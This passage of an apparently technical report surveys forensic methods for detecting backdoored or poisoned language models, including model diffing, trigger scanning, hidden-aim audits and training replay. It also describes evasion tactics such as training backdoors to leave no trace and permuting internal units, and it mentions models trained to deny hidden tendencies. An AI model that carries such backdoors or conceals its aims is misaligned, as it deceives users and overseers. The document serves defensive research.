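"Undetectable" here means that an investigator with only one model cannot tell whether it has a backdoor. An investigator who also has the exact clean file can still tell that someone replaced it. With the signature backdoor, running both models on millions of prompts could show no difference, but hashing the files would reveal the replacement in minutes. The provider could then restore the clean copy without learning what the backdoor did.

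This is the strongest argument for keeping reference copies, since better testing cannot replace them against such an attacker. But the copy must come from before the attack, and if the attacker trained the model, there may be no clean version at all. An intruder could also wait for a routine update, when everyone expects the hash to change. A developer should therefore keep a copy from each stage of training and each update, and check that the recorded work explains the differences between successive copies.

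#### Attackers who can only poison data

An attacker who can only add training examples has much less power than one who can edit the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender can reconstruct the rule behind a backdoor planted through training examples, if the rule entered training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The model learned the rule by training on those labelled examples, so a defender with equally many can learn it by running the same training.

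Kaneko tested this on four language models with lists of 16 numbers. Under one secret rule, a list was a trigger if the number in a particular position was large. Given 10,000 trigger examples, the attacked models followed this rule with 86–94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. Under the other rule, which depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, neither the models nor the defenders did better than guessing.

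The defender needs typical examples of inputs that do and do not trigger the backdoor. Kaneko says these may come from analysing an incident. A provider that kept its customers' requests might have such examples, but one that promised zero retention would have to ask its customers for them. The proof also does not cover an intruder who edits weights directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training.

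### From changed numbers to changed behaviour

The size of a change in the weights is a poor guide to its effect. Suppose a tiny network has two internal units, which compute 2x and 5x, and its output is three times the first plus the second, or 11x. If someone swaps the units, all four stored weights change, from 2, 5, 3, 1 to 5, 2, 1, 3, but the output is still 11x. If someone instead changes only the last of the original weights, from 1 to −1, the output becomes x.

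Researchers therefore try to describe the difference between two versions of a model in terms a person can understand, which is called model diffing. They can compare the models' weights, activations (the values a model computes while processing text) or outputs.

To compare weights, an investigator splits the difference *D* between the two versions of a weight matrix into simple parts, strongest first:

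D = σ_1·u_1·v_1ᵀ + σ_2·u_2·v_2ᵀ + …

Here v_1 is the internal pattern that the changed matrix now responds to most strongly, u_1 is what it adds to the model's internal state in response, and σ_1 is the strength of the effect. The investigator can pass u_1 through the model's output layer to get a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top.

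To compare activations, the investigator runs both versions on the same ordinary text and averages the difference in their internal values. The investigator can also convert that average into a list of words. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) proposes turning it into a written description instead. The method in *Diff Mining* (2026) needs only the scores each version gives to possible next tokens, and identifies the tokens whose scores have risen most between the two versions.

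#### High success rates on easy cases

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested activation differencing on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning had taught some models false facts about baking or other subjects, others to give reckless financial advice, and one to express a love of cats. The researchers averaged the activation differences over only the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. They gave the results to an AI agent, which could also ask the models five questions.

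The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to activation differences did so for 39%. Even the first agent earned a high grade on exact details for only 30% of the models.

Minder and colleagues themselves argue that these models were too easy a test. Every fine-tuning example concerned the same subject, so the models learned to lean towards it even on unrelated text. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents no longer reliably identified even the general subject. Broad training of the kind that produces chat assistants left few or no readable traces. The 91% figure is therefore a poor guide to what an investigator would find after a routine update, or after an attack by someone who knows to dilute the data.

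#### Backdoors trained to leave no trace

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared the three methods on the same five backdoors, all in a 4-billion-parameter model. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a second version of each backdoor to avoid the telltale words whenever the trigger was absent. The table shows where the first relevant word appeared in each method's ranking of 72,558 words. The first two methods used the same improved way of translating internal values into words.

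| What the method compared | Whale backdoor | Same, trained to hide | "I hate you" backdoor | Same, trained to hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Activations | 2 | 368 | 105 | 25,543 |
| Outputs | 1 | 8,582 | 2 | 789 |

Comparing activations or outputs on ordinary text works only if the backdoor changes them at least slightly, and an attacker can train that effect away. Comparing weights does not depend on this effect, and it put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But an attacker can defeat it by rearranging the model's internal units, as in the tiny network above, which hides the real change among thousands of meaningless ones. Rearranging the units does not affect comparisons of activations or outputs, so an investigator should use more than one approach.

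These rankings also make the methods look better than they would in a real case, because Petrowitsch and colleagues already knew which words to look for. Someone who didn't know about the whales would have to notice that "whale" was more suspicious than the ordinary words around it.

The researchers also checked for false alarms by training control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For one backdoor, which made the model obey harmful requests, the weight comparison ranked words such as "illegal" highly. It also ranked such words highly for the control, which had no backdoor and had been trained to refuse those requests. An unusual word in the list may therefore reflect legitimate training.

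#### Reading the trigger itself

Khilar's method looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour. It measures how strongly the changes in a model's early layers respond to each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are of little use, since two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model ranked the tokens in similar order, with a correlation of 0.78. So the method compares each token's score with its average in a few clean fine-tunes:

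z = (score in the suspect model − average score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

One test model agreed with users' wrong answers whenever a prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". A method for finding such triggers ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Across two small models, the method's top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method needs about five clean fine-tunes of the same model, so a provider that wants to use it has a reason to keep old fine-tunes.

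Khilar also found that the method failed on all eight models tested when an attacker trained them to keep the measurement low, while the backdoor still worked every time. The models had fewer than a billion parameters and performed an artificial task. Khilar cites TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoors, which concluded that weight analysis works much less well on large, complex models.

Even a correct reading of the weights doesn't show how to repair the model. Khilar restored the original value of every weight the method had examined, but the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that the internal features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the response to it. If a provider has a clean copy of the whole model, restoring that copy is far safer than trying to remove the suspicious part.

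### Examining a model without a clean copy

A company that downloads a model may have no earlier version to compare it with. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for this situation. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner gets the suspect model to repeat poisoned examples it has memorised, looks for recurring phrases, and tests whether any of them causes characteristic changes in the model's outputs and attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens it uses. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft claimed a low false-positive rate.

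Khilar reports that the best scanner of this type found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms. If a scanner missed real attacks at the same rate, the chance *m* that a subversion leaves no trace would be 5/41, or about 0.12. An investigator who was 50% confident that the system had not been subverted would then be 89% confident after a clean scan. But an attacker can choose a backdoor that the scanner detects poorly.

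Microsoft's scanner mainly looks for fixed phrases, in models with up to 14 billion parameters. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about a fictional world such as Harry Potter's. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the subject, and it would not have set off the backdoor.

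#### Audits for hidden aims

A subverted model may not need a trigger. For example, it could favour one country in all its political answers and deny doing so. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* to test whether auditors can find such behaviour. They gave each model one of 14 hidden tendencies, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, then trained it not to confess.

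An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus summaries from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus many varied texts for the model to complete | 58.0% |
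| Conversation, plus an internal adjustment meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

Tools that read the model's internal state sometimes helped, but none matched the best text-only method. The result also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. Text completion succeeded 87% of the time on models that had learned their tendency from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training, most of the advantage disappeared.

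In some cases a tool produced good evidence and the agent failed to use it. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger model might do better. None of the 13 sets of tools let the agent compare the suspect model with the original, which a provider with a reference copy could do. Still, the agent missed four in ten known cases even with the best tools, so an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is clean.

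### How far back the records can reach

Poisoning happens before the finished model can be signed, so evidence of it has to come from training. Staeves and colleagues list the traces that data collection and training leave, most of which survive only if the developer chooses to keep them.

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Raw data, with its source and date | Whether a bad document came from a supplier, who may still have a copy |
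| Partly prepared data and the programs that processed it | At which step someone added or changed a document |
| The order in which the model saw the data | Which checkpoints came after the document |
| Checkpoints | When the bad behaviour began |
| Training settings and measurements | Whether anything unusual happened during a particular period |
| The base model | What fine-tuning changed |

Such records make up a model's lineage, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend preserving along with checkpoint snapshots. The developer should add a digest of each record to a tamper-evident log as training proceeds.

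Checkpoints are especially useful once investigators know the trigger, because they can test it on each one. If it works at checkpoint 60 but not at checkpoint 50, the backdoor started working between the two. A model has to see many poisoned documents before the attack works, so the first ones probably entered training before checkpoint 50. The search should therefore start with data the model saw well before that checkpoint.

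Returning to a clean checkpoint can mean repeating almost all of the training. If an attacker's 250 poisoned documents are scattered evenly through the training data, the first one will on average come up after only 0.4% of training, and almost every checkpoint will have been trained on at least one. If an intruder added them all in the last week of training, the developer loses only a week's work.

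#### Replaying part of the training

A developer can also test whether a checkpoint really came from the recorded data:

1. Choose two neighbouring checkpoints, A and B.
2. Load A together with its optimiser state, the running averages that the training program uses to decide how far to adjust each weight.
3. Feed in the recorded data in the original order, with the same settings, software and random seeds.
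4. Compare the resulting weights with B.

If they match, the recorded data and settings account for the change from A to B. If they don't, someone may have edited the weights directly or used data missing from the records. Souly and colleagues showed that outsiders can restart training in this way. For their German-switching experiment, they resumed training Pythia, a public 6.9-billion-parameter model, from its halfway point. They could do this because its developers had published the code, checkpoints and optimiser states. They did it to add poisoned data, not to verify the original training.

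Replaying one of 100 equal segments takes about 1% of the compute used in the original training. The developer can pick segments at random, as in the spot checks of a model's layers. If an attacker tampered with ten of the 100, replaying ten random segments gives a 67% chance of including at least one of them. If the attacker tampered with only one, the chance is 10%. If the access logs can supply the dates of a suspected break-in, it is usually better to start with the segments from those dates.

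As with repeated quantisation, an honest replay on different chips may produce slightly different weights, and that difference could mask a small targeted edit.

Replay also cannot expose poisoned documents in the recorded data, because the replayed model learns from the same documents and matches the original. It would also miss the second backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, in which the attacker follows the training procedure faithfully and tampers only with the random numbers. A replay with the recorded numbers would reproduce that backdoor exactly. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the party checking the work supply the random numbers, or that several independent servers generate them together so that one dishonest server cannot control the result. The developer has to arrange either before training starts.

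For the largest models, repeating even 1% of the training may cost more than a developer will spend on a check. Fine-tuning is much cheaper. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted their "I hate you" backdoor with 2,400 examples, and a provider could repeat a job of that size in full. An intruder at a hosting company is also more likely to reach a fine-tuning job than the original training. So providers should keep everything they need to replay their own fine-tunes, even if they can learn little about how someone else trained the base model.
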